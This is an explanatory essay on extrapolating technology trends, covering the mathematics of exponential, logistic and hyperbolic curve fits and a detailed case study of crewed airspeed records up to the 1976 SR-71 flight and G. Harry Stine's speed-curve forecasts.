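# Extrapolating technology trends, from aircraft speed to AI capabilities

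## How a curve fitted to the past becomes a forecast

In trend extrapolation, a forecaster fits a curve to past values of some measure of a technology's performance and extends the curve to predict future values. Planners have applied the method to aircraft, weapons, computer chips and solar panels. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), where the measures include the computation that goes into a model and the length of the tasks it can complete. The results have been mixed. The airspeed record for crewed aircraft rose for decades but has not changed since 1976, while some other trends continued for years after experts expected them to flatten. The mathematics behind these forecasts is short and explains many of the failures.

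### Measures, doubling times and the logarithmic scale

A performance measure is a number that describes the state of a technology at a given time, such as kilometres per hour or cost per watt. The choice of measure can determine whether there is a trend at all. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2021), in *Anticipating the Next Technology*, looked for a measure of infantry weapons from 1200 to 2018. Muzzle energy, an obvious candidate, followed no regular path, so they combined muzzle velocity, range, rate of fire and projectile mass into a single figure. This figure rises smoothly from the longbow to the assault rifle, partly because they chose the weights and the growth curve together to make them agree. They also tried five growth curves on their 120 data points, and the quality of the fit differed relatively little between them.

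Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. A machine that scores 100 and improves by 26% a year will score 126 after one year, 159 after two and 200 after three, so its score doubles every three years. In thirty years the score doubles ten times, which multiplies it by 1,024, to about 102,000. On an ordinary graph, the first fifteen years look almost flat because the score has only reached 3,200 by then. A logarithmic scale gives equal ratios equal distances, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 50,000 to 100,000, and exponential growth becomes a straight line. The scale also makes errors look small. On a logarithmic graph that runs from 100 to 100,000, a forecast that misses by a factor of two is off by a tenth of the graph's height.

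Most forecasters plot performance against the calendar, though Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, replaces the calendar with output.

### Three curves and their assumptions

The exponential curve has the formula

y(t) = y₀ · e^(kt)

where y₀ is the starting value and k the growth rate; the doubling time is 0.693/k. Anyone who extends it assumes that the percentage rate seen in the fitting window, the stretch of past data behind the fit, will hold for as long as the forecast runs. There is no term in the formula that could slow it.

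The logistic curve, the commonest S-curve, adds such a term:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling and t₀ the inflection point, where growth is fastest and y is half of L. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that the percentage growth rate at any moment is k(1 − y/L). While y is tiny next to L, this rate is close to k and growth is almost exactly exponential. When y reaches half the ceiling, the percentage rate has fallen by half. A logistic forecast therefore assumes a fixed ceiling and a percentage growth rate that falls in a straight line as y rises, from the very beginning. The second assumption makes the second half of the curve a mirror image of the first. This symmetry is doubtful as a general rule, because Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, compiled 120 histories of technology adoption and found them systematically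 lopsided.

The hyperbolic curve bends the other way:

y(t) = C / (t_c − t)

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate of y rises in proportion to y, and y reaches infinity at the date t_c. Each doubling takes half the time remaining before t_c, so a hundred years before t_c the next doubling takes fifty years and the one after it takes twenty-five.

Exponential and hyperbolic growth can both be described by the absolute growth rate r · y^p. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) uses this form for epidemics, with p between 0 and 1. Growth is exponential at p = 1, slower than exponential below that, and hyperbolic at p = 2. Depending on the value of p estimated from past data, a forecast can therefore show slower-than-exponential growth or growth that becomes infinite on a fixed date.

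In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated in *Doomsday* that human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two millennia. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they fitted the curve to 24 population estimates from the years 0 to 1958 and got an exponent p of about 2. The curve did well for a while, and in 1994 the population was above it. As *End of the world in 2026?* shows, the population then dropped below the curve around 2000, and in 2026 it stands at a little over eight billion. According to the same page, a hyperbola with a slightly different exponent that reaches infinity in about 2100 also fits reasonably well, so a good match over two thousand years did not fix the date to within a lifetime. Yakovenko, in *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, adds that the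 earliest growth was exponential rather than hyperbolic, at a rate that works out to one doubling in about 1,440 years, and sped up only gradually.

### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

A quantity that starts at 1 and initially doubles every year could keep growing exponentially forever, or it could follow a logistic curve with the same initial growth rate and a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Shortfall of the logistic |
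|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 5.9% |
| **6.8** | **112** | **101** | **10%** |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 20% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 80% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 943 | 94% |

The logistic curve falls 10% below the exponential after 6.8 years, when it has reached a tenth of its ceiling. The shortfall is always nearly equal to the share of the ceiling already reached, so a forecaster whose measurements are accurate to within 10% is unlikely to notice the slowdown before then.

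In practice the problem is worse, because the forecaster has to estimate the initial growth rate from the same data. An exponential that doubles every 1.013 years is within 2% of the logistic's value in every year from 0 to 6. By year 14 the exponential reaches about 14,600, while the logistic reaches 943.

Now suppose the forecaster is sure the curve is logistic. Three exact values then determine it. The table below shows the ceiling calculated when the last of the three measurements is slightly wrong, first for years 0, 3 and 6, then for years 6, 9 and 12, which span the inflection point.

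| Error in the last measurement | Ceiling from years 0, 3, 6 | Ceiling from years 6, 9, 12 |
|---|---|---|
| −5% | 467 | 922 |
| −2% | 693 | 968 |
| none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| +2% | 1,741 | 1,033 |
| +5% | no finite ceiling | 1,084 |

The quantity grows 7.94-fold in the first three years. Another 7.94-fold rise would bring it to 63.1 in year 6, while the logistic curve brings it to 60.2. That gap of 2.9 is the only evidence for a ceiling. A 2% error in the last measurement would amount to 1.2, and a 5% error is enough to close the gap, in which case no logistic curve passes through the points.

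The early years of a logistic curve show a faint trace of its ceiling, but forecasters can use it only if they have other grounds for believing that the curve is logistic. Usually they don't know that it is. Sandberg and colleagues constructed S-curves that are purely exponential until the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Below that level, even infinitely many perfect measurements would not distinguish a ceiling of 1,000 from one of 5,000. Their practical example is a new product whose first buyers are enthusiasts. If later buyers behave differently, sales to the enthusiasts provide no information about where the market will saturate.

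### Least squares, on raw values or on logarithms

Forecasters usually choose a curve's parameters by least squares. They measure each candidate curve's vertical distance from every data point, square the distances and add them up, and keep the curve with the smallest total.

The distance between a curve and a data point depends on the scale. Suppose seven yearly values double each year from 1 to 64, and a curve misses each of them by 10%. In raw units, it misses the first by 0.1 and the last by 6.4. When these misses are squared and added, the last point contributes 75% of the total and the last two together contribute 94%, so a fit to raw values mostly reflects the latest, largest points. On a logarithmic scale, a 10% miss is the same distance everywhere, so each point contributes a seventh of the total.

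The choice of method also affects the forecast. If the seven values are exact, both methods predict 1,024 for year 10. If the last value is 20% too low, at 51.2 instead of 64, an exponential fitted to the raw values predicts about 540 and one fitted to the logarithms about 840. If the first value is 20% too low instead, the raw fit predicts 1,026 and the logarithmic fit 1,173. Neither method is reliable in every case. Fitting to logarithms suits measurements whose errors are proportional to their size, which is plausible for something that has grown a thousandfold. But it gives the oldest data, which are often the least accurate, as much weight as the newest.

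### How uncertain an estimated ceiling is

In the best-known attempt to quantify the uncertainty of S-curve fits, Debecker and Modis (1994) ran some 35,000 logistic fits on artificial data in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the ceiling stays below 20% with 90% confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, quoted the same result with 95% confidence, so the exact confidence level deserves some caution.

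Wagenvoort's simulations are more informative about data that stop earlier. He drew 10,000 artificial histories of 50 observations from a known logistic curve and fitted each in two ways. One fit used a scale related to the logarithm, which matched the proportional errors he had added; the other used raw values. With data up to 5% of the true ceiling, the first method typically put the ceiling at 0.4 of its real height, and the middle half of its estimates ran from 0.2 to 0.55. The raw fit had a median of 0.7, closer to the truth, but the middle half of its estimates ran from 0.2 to 20 times the real height. Estimates tended to be too low until the data covered 30 to 40% of the curve. The same tendency appeared when he changed the type of error and when he replaced the logistic with a lopsided S-curve. The estimated growth rate was about right throughout.

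In Modis's experience too, fitted S-curves tend to flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure permits. To compensate, he runs several fits with different weights on the data and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. This correction is sensible but leaves much to the forecaster's judgment. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, which he considered within the expected error.

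The low bias also undermines the 1994 rule, because a forecaster has only the fitted curve to judge whether the data cover half of the curve. Sandberg and colleagues observed that early estimates of a ceiling tend to drift towards twice the current value, and that the estimated inflection point tends to sit close to the present. Where this happens, the data will seem to cover half of the curve at almost any stage, whether or not they do. This does not always happen. Wagenvoort's typical estimate at 5% of the ceiling was eight times the current value, though still too low. Sandberg and colleagues advise treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth will slow early and sharply.

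A curve can fit past data closely and still forecast poorly. Faranda, Pérez Castillo and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation*, fitted logistic curves to early Covid-19 case counts. For the French data, R², the usual measure of fit, stayed above 0.99 (1 is perfect) whatever start and end dates they chose for the fitting window. For each of three countries, they then replaced the last data point with a random value that varied by about 20%, and repeated this a hundred times. The resulting forecasts for the United Kingdom, then early in its outbreak, varied too widely to be a useful guide to the final total. The forecasts for Italy, which was further along, varied less. Similar changes to the first or middle point made very little difference, as one would expect of a fit to raw values.

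Outside knowledge improves a forecast more than extra precision does. For example, an epidemic cannot infect more people than there are, and a market share cannot pass 100%. Sandberg and colleagues also tested how much it helps to know the growth rate in advance. They ran 500 trials, each with five noisy points from before the inflection point and a true ceiling of 1. Their average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 without the growth rate and 1.04 with it. Both averages are somewhat flattering, because the calculation assumed from the start that the ceiling was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer. Even when a ceiling is known to exist, its height can be hard to estimate. The amount of oil in the ground is finite, yet Sandberg and colleagues report a long series of forecasts, going back to the 1950s, that put the world's peak of production too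 early.

### Envelope curves

A single technology may well follow an S-curve while performance at the job it does keeps improving, because another technology takes over. Forecasters draw an envelope curve over the whole succession of technologies. Penn State's *Technological Forecasting* describes the technique as a combination of growth curves and trend extrapolation, with an S-curve for each technology and a trend across them.

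Suppose that one technology levels off at 10, its successor at 100 and the next at 1,000, and that each reaches its ceiling ten years after the one before. The envelope then rises tenfold per decade, doubling about every three years, even though each technology under it stalls. A forecaster who extends the envelope for another decade predicts 10,000. That prediction depends on the timely arrival of a fourth technology with a ceiling ten times higher, which may not exist even as a rough design when the forecast is made. If it doesn't arrive, performance stays at 1,000, but the data available at the time of the forecast are the same either way.

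Modis offers the best defence of the assumption. He argues that a trend holds under "natural circumstances", meaning every type of event that occurred during the historical window. When marketers objected that a competitor might launch a powerful new product, he asked how often that had already happened. They said many times, and he replied that the curve therefore already included such launches. By the same reasoning, the slope of an envelope that spans several changes of technology already includes the effect of successors. The argument is stronger when the window contains more such events. Hundreds of small improvements by competing firms are a fair sample of what is natural, but the envelope in the example rests on only two successions, which are weak evidence for a third.

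## Aircraft speed records from 1906 to 1976

The Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont set the first official airspeed record in November 1906, when he flew at 25.65 mph over Bagatelle, in Paris. The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI), founded the year before, has ratified speed records ever since, and few technologies have such a long series of exact measurements. The record for crewed aircraft that take off under their own power is 2,193 mph, which was set in July 1976 and still stands.

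### Seven records and the engines behind them

| Year | Aircraft | Propulsion | Speed (mph) | Growth per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Piston engine and propeller | 25.65 | |
| 1920 | Nieuport-Delage 29V | Piston engine and propeller | 171 | 15% |
| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | Piston engine, two propellers | 440.5 | 6.6% |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Turbojet | 606 | 2.9% |
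| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Turbojet with afterburner | 1,132 | 6.2% |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Turbojet with afterburner (J58) | 2,070 | 6.8% |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Turbojet with afterburner (J58) | 2,193 | 0.5% |

Every official record holder before the Second World War had a piston engine. The M.C.72, an Italian seaplane, needed 3,100 horsepower and two propellers turning in opposite directions to set its record, and no piston-engined seaplane has flown faster. Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound. The record for piston aircraft has risen only 13% in 78 years, from 469 mph in 1939 to 532 mph in 2017.

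The overall record kept climbing because turbojets took over from propellers. In a turbojet, spinning blades compress the incoming air, fuel burns in it, and the hot exhaust pushes the aircraft forward. Later jets added an afterburner, which burns more fuel in the exhaust. The speed record is therefore an envelope curve over successive technologies, and the curve for propeller aircraft levels off beneath it.

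The YF-12A and the SR-71, which set the last two records, were both derived from the A-12, a spy plane that Lockheed built for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and first flew in 1962 (Merlin, 2013, *Blackbird Facts*). The YF-12A was an interceptor version and the SR-71 a two-seat reconnaissance version.

Secrecy also distorts the official series. In October 1941 a German rocket aircraft, the Me 163A, reached 624 mph, a speed that the official record did not clearly pass until August 1947. Counting that flight would raise the growth rate after 1934 to about 5% a year, so the war explains much of the slow growth that the table shows for that decade.

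Unofficial flights also beat the official record in the 1960s. According to *Archangel* (Robarge, 2012), a history of the A-12 by the CIA's chief historian, the White House announced in February 1964 that the new Lockheed aircraft had repeatedly broken the Soviet record of 1,665 mph in secret. President Johnson ordered a public demonstration, but CIA leaders refused to risk an A-12, so the official record stood for over a year until the Air Force's YF-12A broke it. On 8 May 1965, a week after that flight, an A-12 reached 2,171 mph by Merlin's figures, or slightly over 2,200 by Robarge's. If the A-12 flight is counted, the 6% gain between 1965 and 1976 shrinks to 1% using Merlin's figure and disappears using Robarge's.

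The 1976 record also did not come from a push for more speed, so the plateau really began in 1965. *Absolute Blackbirds* (Rhodes, 2011) describes how Air Force officers wanted a notable flight for the US bicentennial, rejected a trip around the world, and looked for records that an SR-71 could break on an ordinary training sortie.

### Linear or exponential growth

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* (2020) is part of a search for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It uses the same official series, which AI Impacts took from Wikipedia without verifying, and treats progress as linear. On that basis, the record rose by 16 mph a year until 1955 and by 129 mph a year from then until 1965. The rate changed with the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft that beat the previous record by 310 mph. That jump equals 19 years of progress at the earlier rate, and it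 is the only one in the series that AI Impacts puts above ten years.

Most of this break disappears on a logarithmic scale. The record grew by an average of 7.4% a year from 1906 to 1955 and by 10% a year from 1955 to 1965. The percentage growth rate therefore rose by about a third, while the yearly gain in miles per hour rose eightfold. The Fairey Delta 2 raised the record by 38%, equal to four and a half years of growth at the pre-1955 rate.

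Exponential growth is still only a rough description. The rate before 1920, 15% a year, is high largely because the starting point was very low. Wilbur Wright had flown at about 38 mph in 1904, but not officially. From 1920 to 1955, growth was 4.5% a year, and compared with that rate the later decade again looks like a marked acceleration. Growth also varied within periods. From 1945 to 1955, as jets approached and then passed the speed of sound, the record rose by just 3% a year.

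From 1920 to 1965, however, an exponential fits the record much better than a straight line. A straight line has a constant slope, but the record rose by less than 20 mph a year in some decades and by 129 mph a year in another.

### Extending the curve beyond 1965

The simplest forecast needs only two records. The record rose from 171.0 mph on 7 February 1920 to 2,070.1 mph on 1 May 1965. That is a factor of 12.1, or 3.6 doublings in 45.2 years, so the doubling time is 12.6 years. If the trend had continued for another 11.2 years, the record in July 1976 would have been 2,070 × 2^(11.2/12.6), or about 3,850 mph. By the end of 2026 it would be 62,000 mph.

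A regression uses more of the data. The fits below apply least squares to the logarithm of the best official speed from each calendar year in which the record rose. There are 26 such years from 1920 to 1965.

| Basis of the forecast | Doubling time (years) | 1976 (mph) | 2026 (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First record of 1920 and record of 1965 | 12.6 | 3,850 | 62,000 |
| Regression, 1920–1965 | 15.0 | 2,800 | 28,000 |
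| Regression, 1920–1939 | 13.9 | 3,470 | 42,000 |
| Regression, 1945–1965 | 10.5 | 4,140 | 111,000 |
| Straight line from 1965 at 129 mph a year | none | 3,520 | 10,000 |
| Actual record | | 2,193 | 2,193 |

The full regression comes closest for 1976, with an error of 28%, but only because its line starts too low, passing 19% below the 1965 record. Its R² is high, at 0.96, but this does not indicate that the speed record would stop rising. Assuming linear growth does not fix the forecast, which is then 60% too high for 1976 and more than four times too high for 2026.

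The regression that ends in 1939 shows that a successful test can be misleading. All of its data come from propeller aircraft, and by 1939 the record had already fallen 15% below the fitted line. The line predicts 1,050 mph for 1952, when the record was 699 mph. Its prediction of 2,005 mph for 1965 is just 3% below the actual record, but its prediction for 1976 is 58% too high.

A cautious forecaster could also have predicted too low a speed. Extending the growth from 1945 to 1955 would have given about 1,110 mph for 1965, little more than half the actual record.

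Physics gives one upper bound that could have been known in advance. At around 17,500 mph an object moves fast enough to orbit the Earth, and an aircraft flying any faster would have to push itself downwards to stay in the atmosphere. The two-point curve crosses this speed early in 2004. Anyone could have worked out in 1965 that the trend had at most about three doublings left. But the bound is eight times the speed at which the record stopped, so it was little help in predicting when the record would stop rising.

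### Heat, drag and the engine

Air that an aircraft brings to a stop heats up. To a good approximation, its temperature is

T₀ = T(1 + 0.2M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins and M is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. At the height of the 1976 record, 80,600 feet, the surrounding air is at about 221 K, or −52°C. The formula gives 400°C at Mach 3.2, 427°C at Mach 3.29 and about 650°C at Mach 4. Because the rise depends on the square of speed, a modest gain in speed costs a large rise in temperature. At the 3,850 mph forecast for 1976, nearly Mach 6, the air would be above 1,200°C.

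Lockheed's engineers had to design the A-12 around this heat. Robarge reports that most of the aircraft's skin reached 260 to 315°C, with spots near the engines above 540°C. Aluminium could not withstand such temperatures and steel was too heavy, so titanium alloy made up more than 90% of the airframe. The titanium broke drills, and chlorine in the local tap water ruined its welds. Lockheed never found a fuel-tank sealant that could withstand both the fuel and the expansion of the metal, so the aircraft leaked fuel on the ground.

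The engine had its own temperature limit. Law (2013), in *SR-71 Propulsion System*, lists the requirements for the J58, which had to accept air at up to 427°C, compared with 121°C for the earlier J75. According to The National Interest's *The SR-71 Blackbird Could Hit Mach 3.49 (But There Is a Catch)*, the manufacturer, Pratt & Whitney, would not guarantee the J58 above 427°C because it might start to lose turbine blades. By the formula, that temperature corresponds to Mach 3.29. The record flight took place at Mach 3.3, with an engine temperature close to 427°C, according to FAI's *40 Years Ago Today* (2016). The crew fell 7 mph short of the 2,200 mph they had hoped to reach.

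Sources disagree about which temperature limited the aircraft's speed. Merlin says it was the temperature of the structure, while a crew member quoted in The National Interest, which took the quote from another website, says it was the temperature at the engine inlet. The two limits are close, as expected in an aircraft designed to cruise at Mach 3.2, and both result from the same heating.

Above Mach 3.3 the shape of the aircraft also became a problem. A turbojet needs air that enters at less than half the speed of sound, so the inlet has to slow the air without wasting its pressure. On the Blackbirds, a movable cone in each inlet did this by holding a series of shock waves in place. Law calculates that the inlet supplied 13% of the thrust at Mach 2.2 and 54% at Mach 3.2, while the engine's share fell from 73% to 17% and the exhaust nozzle supplied the rest. If the last shock wave slipped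 forward out of the inlet, thrust collapsed, drag rose sharply and the aircraft swung to one side. Engineers call this an unstart, and Rhodes recounts one on the second pass of the record flight. The cone reached the end of its travel at about Mach 3.55. Jackson (2001), in *Aircraft Speed Records*, adds that the shock wave from the nose would have hit the engine housings between Mach 3.6 and 3.8, and parts of the structure would have begun to fail at about Mach 3.5.

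At a fixed height, drag grows with roughly the square of speed, so doubling the speed takes four times the thrust and eight times the power. An aircraft can avoid much of this increase by climbing into thinner air, which is one reason the SR-71 cruised above 74,000 feet. But thinner air also brings the engines less oxygen, and climbing does not remove the heating at high speed. Even at its design height, the A-12 burned 22,000 pounds of fuel an hour and depended on tanker aircraft.

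These limits explain why no Blackbird could go much beyond 2,200 mph. They do not explain why nobody built a different aircraft.

### The end of the demand for speed

The CIA had wanted speed for spying on the Soviet Union. Its U-2 planes flew over the country at 70,000 feet, but by 1956 Soviet radar could already track them. Kelly Johnson, Lockheed's chief engineer, saw no point in a slightly better aircraft that Soviet defences would catch up with in two years, so he aimed for one that would stay ahead of them for a decade.

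Robarge describes how the aircraft lost its task before it was ready. Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960. The United States then stopped its flights over Soviet territory, and President Kennedy later said publicly that they would not resume. Soviet air defences also improved until they could track even a Mach 3 aircraft at the edge of space. By 1965 reconnaissance satellites had made crewed flights over the Soviet Union unnecessary for strategic intelligence. Satellites have to travel at orbital speed anyway, and they carry no pilot for an enemy to capture.

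Satellites could not respond quickly to events, so the Blackbirds remained useful in regional conflicts. The A-12 flew 29 missions before it left service in 1968, and the SR-71 continued for decades. But the Blackbirds were already fast enough for these missions. The record pilot Eldon Joersz told Rhodes that after the 1976 flights, the aerospace industry turned from speed and altitude to manoeuvrability and stealth. Civil aviation did not replace the military as a customer for faster aircraft. Concorde, the fastest airliner in regular service, cruised at around Mach 2.

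Further increases in speed were expensive. According to Robarge, Lockheed originally quoted $96.6 million for twelve A-12s. In November 1963 the head of the CIA told President Johnson that the programme, which by then covered fifteen aircraft including the Air Force's versions, had spent $400 million and needed another $300 million. That money bought an increase from about Mach 2.5 to Mach 3.3. A faster successor would have needed a new engine and a structure that could withstand more heat, and there would have been less military reason to build it.

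### How the category changes the answer

Some aircraft have flown much faster than 2,193 mph but are not in the main series because of their engines, their launch method or their lack of a crew. The last column below shows the speed given by the curve through the 1920 and 1965 records for the date of each flight.

| Flight | Category | Date | Speed (mph) | Two-point curve (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
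| X-15A-2 | Crewed rocket aircraft, dropped from a bomber | October 1967 | 4,520 | 2,370 |
| SR-71 | Crewed jet that takes off unaided | July 1976 | 2,193 | 3,850 |
| Space Shuttle Columbia | Crewed winged vehicle returning from orbit | April 1981 | about 17,000 | 4,990 |
| X-43A | Uncrewed jet, boosted by a rocket | November 2004 | 6,755 | 18,300 |

If rocket aircraft are included, the 1965 forecast looks too low. The X-15 reached a speed in 1967 that the curve does not reach until 1979. If the Shuttle is included, the record in 1981 is more than three times the speed on the curve. If only jets count, but uncrewed ones are allowed, the record rises again in 2004 but remains below the curve. Aircraft speed can therefore be ahead of the trend, behind it or stationary, depending on a definition that the forecaster may not have thought about.

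A forecaster could choose the category afterwards to suit an argument. The main series is reasonable for forecasting what passengers or pilots will be able to do, since it leaves out machines that cannot take off by themselves. But Air Force Flight Test Center's *October 3, 1967* still lists the X-15's flight as the fastest by any crewed airplane, so the rocket record also stopped rising, nine years before the main record and at twice the speed.

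Official bodies also categorize speed records differently. FAI's *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)* lists the 1976 flight as a turbojet record for landplanes, now retired because the rules changed. CIA's *About the A-12 OXCART* credits the A-12, at Mach 3.29, with the speed record for piloted jets. NASA (2004) counts the X-43A as surpassing the SR-71 among aircraft with air-breathing engines. Jackson notes the purist's objection that a rocket accelerated the X-43A to its test speed and that its own engine ran for only a few seconds.

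### Whether engines had reached a fundamental limit

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on AI forecasts, uses the airspeed record as an example. It attributes the plateau to the final technology, the ramjet, reaching its limit at about 3,500 km/h (2,175 mph), and to a lack of economic or regulatory will to develop anything better.

The first part is weak. A ramjet has no compressor blades and relies on forward speed to compress the air. The Blackbirds had turbojets, although at top speed their inlets did so much of the compression that the engines worked partly like ramjets. More importantly, ramjets could exceed 3,500 km/h. The uncrewed Lockheed X-7, built to test ramjets, had reached 2,881 mph (about 4,640 km/h) in the 1950s.

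Crewed ramjet aircraft got as far as serious proposals. In 1959 the aircraft maker Convair offered the CIA the FISH, a small piloted ramjet designed to fly at Mach 4.2 and 90,000 feet after release from a fast bomber. Robarge writes that it lost because its engines were unproven, the bomber might not have reached launch speed, and the Air Force then cancelled the bomber. No one knows whether the FISH would have worked. It also would not have counted in the main series, because a ramjet produces no thrust at a standstill and the FISH could not have taken off by itself.

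Heating was not an absolute barrier at these speeds either. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Real X-Jet* calls the airframe heating at Mach 3.2 "not insurmountable" in itself. The X-15, built largely of a nickel alloy, went twice as fast. According to This Day in Aviation's *3 October 1967*, temperatures on its record flight reached 1,482°C, and the heat began to melt and burn through the structure. That flight lasted just over eight minutes, whereas an aircraft that cruised at such speeds would have had to withstand the heat for hours.

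The scramjet, a ramjet in which the air stays supersonic as the fuel burns, can work at even higher speeds. The X-43A, a 12-foot vehicle fuelled by hydrogen, reached Mach 9.6 at about 109,000 feet, by NASA's later analysis. On the previous flight, at nearly Mach 7, the engine had run for 11 seconds. The programme cost about $230 million over eight years for three single-use vehicles, according to the defence website 19FortyFive, citing NASA. The flights showed that an air-breathing engine can work at three times the SR-71's speed, but not that it could power a crewed aircraft, power a take-off from a runway or run for an hour.

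Physical limits thus ruled out a much faster Blackbird and made a crewed jet that could cruise at Mach 5 or 6 very difficult to build. But they allowed a crewed jet somewhat faster than 2,193 mph, and engineers had plausible designs for one before the A-12 first flew. Unwillingness to pay for such a jet must therefore explain most of the fifty years without a new record since 1976.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that a good engineer and a good economist could have predicted that speed records would stop rising. The engineering part was feasible, because by 1959 Lockheed had settled on Mach 3.2 and had little margin left in the design. The economic part was harder, because when the CIA signed the contract for the A-12 in February 1960, U-2s could still fly over the Soviet Union and nobody yet knew whether the first spy satellites would be reliable.

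## Forecasts made from the speed curve in the 1950s and 1960s

Several forecasters extended speed curves while speeds were still rising. By one account, a curve drawn in 1953 predicted the date of the first satellite almost exactly. An extension of the same curve in 1961 implied that people would travel at nearly infinite speed by 1982.

### The Air Force curve of 1953

G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer and science fiction writer, described one such forecast in his 1961 essay *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*. He says that members of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the speeds of vehicles through history and extended the curve. They concluded that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity, about 17,500 mph, late in 1957, and escape velocity, about 25,000 mph, shortly afterwards. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, and its Luna 1 probe reached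 escape velocity in January 1959.

If Stine is right, the forecast was remarkable, because the United States had no space programme in 1953. According to an editorial note to Salter (1952), in *Engineering Techniques in Relation to Human Travel at Upper Altitudes*, few scientists outside rocketry took human space travel seriously until the middle or late 1950s.

But Stine was writing more than three years after Sputnik, and he was an interested party. According to the introduction to his essay, he worked closely with Colonel William O. Davis, a former chief of the same Air Force office. Davis could have told him about the chart, but the connection also gave Stine a reason to praise it. Stine argues in the essay that most forecasts are too timid. He also dates the first Mach 2 flight to 1952, but it took place in November 1953, so his list of data points is probably not an exact copy of a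 chart from that year.

*Harnessing the Genie* (Gorn 1988), an official history of Air Force forecasting, covers five major studies between 1945 and 1986, none of them from 1953. Stine says the officers drew the curve to persuade the Air Force to get moving on space flight, and a history of large studies could easily leave out a chart made for an internal argument. The omission therefore doesn't refute him, but it leaves his account as the only evidence for the forecast.

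### How the curve reached orbit

Stine's earliest point is a man running in 30,000 BC. The table below uses his speeds and dates, with the late 1930s taken as 1938 and Mach 2 as 1,320 mph, and adds Sputnik.

| Interval | Speed (mph) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Runner to horse, 30,000 to 2000 BC | 10 to 30 | 17,700 |
| Horse to express train, 2000 BC to 1905 | 30 to 128 | 1,900 |
| Train to aeroplane, 1905 to 1938 | 128 to 500 | 17 |
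| Aeroplane to rocket aircraft, 1938 to 1952 | 500 to 1,320 | 10 |
| Rocket aircraft to Sputnik, 1952 to 1957 | 1,320 to 17,500 | 1.3 |

The doubling time shrinks at every step. Growth whose percentage rate rises is called superexponential, and it bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale. Some recent forecasts of AI progress also assume it. Stine noticed the bend and tried compressing the time axis as well, but the curve still turned upwards.

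The forecast would have failed without the bend. Between 1938 and 1952, speed was doubling every ten years. At that rate, it would have risen from Mach 2 in 1952 to orbital velocity in about 1989. Stine recalls that science-fiction writers, himself included, used a straight exponential and generally expected space flight around 1975.

He gives no formula for the Air Force curve, and the officers may have drawn it by eye. A hyperbola through his points for 1938 and 1952 gives an idea of how such a curve behaves:

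v = 11,270 / (1960.5 − t)

This hyperbola reaches orbital velocity in late 1959, only two years after Sputnik, and infinity about eight months later. Both dates are very sensitive to the choice of points. Replacing the 1938 point (500 mph) with one from 1925 (200 mph) moves them more than three years earlier, so a hyperbola fitted in 1953 could have predicted orbital velocity either before or after 1957.

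The points on Stine's curve also came from different kinds of vehicle. The flights at Mach 1 and Mach 2 used rocket aircraft launched from bombers, and such aircraft do not count towards the main airspeed record. That record was 699 mph in 1952, and the curve through its 1920 and 1965 values does not reach orbital velocity until 2004. So the change from air-breathing engines to rockets had already pushed Stine's curve upwards before anyone extended it.

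Sputnik also had no crew. Stine's instructions for drawing the curve allow crewed vehicles, uncrewed ones or both, which made it easier for the forecast to come true. Yuri Gagarin became the first person to reach orbital velocity in April 1961, more than three years after the date the officers gave. The early part of a consistent curve for uncrewed objects would have looked quite different, because artillery shells flew faster than any vehicle for centuries. The curve would also have to include the German V-2 rocket, which reached about 3,500 mph in the 1940s.

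### Near-infinite speed by 1982

In 1961 Stine extended the curve himself. He wrote that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", and worried that this might be too conservative. He correctly expected a crewed vehicle to reach orbital velocity in 1961, but he also expected one to reach escape velocity soon after. Astronauts first came close to escape velocity in December 1968, on the way to the Moon. The crew of Apollo 10 reached about 24,800 mph in 1969, and nobody had flown faster by 1982.

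Stine understood that he was extending an envelope curve over successive types of vehicle. In 1953 the aeroplane's successor, the rocket, already existed. The V-2 had been flying for a decade, and reaching orbital velocity required larger rockets of a known kind. In 1961, however, Stine had no candidate to succeed the rocket. He admitted he had no idea how anyone would achieve near-infinite speed, but inferred from the curve that a major scientific breakthrough must be coming. The curve could not be evidence for that breakthrough, because extending it to 1982 already assumed one.

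The forecast was also physically impossible, because nothing with mass can reach the speed of light, about 670 million mph. Physicists had known this for more than half a century. The science writer Damien Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, considered whether the prediction might still hold for a speed close to that of light, and found that the energy needed would be enormous. Stine also had a curve for energy, according to which each person would control the equivalent of the sun's entire output by 1981.

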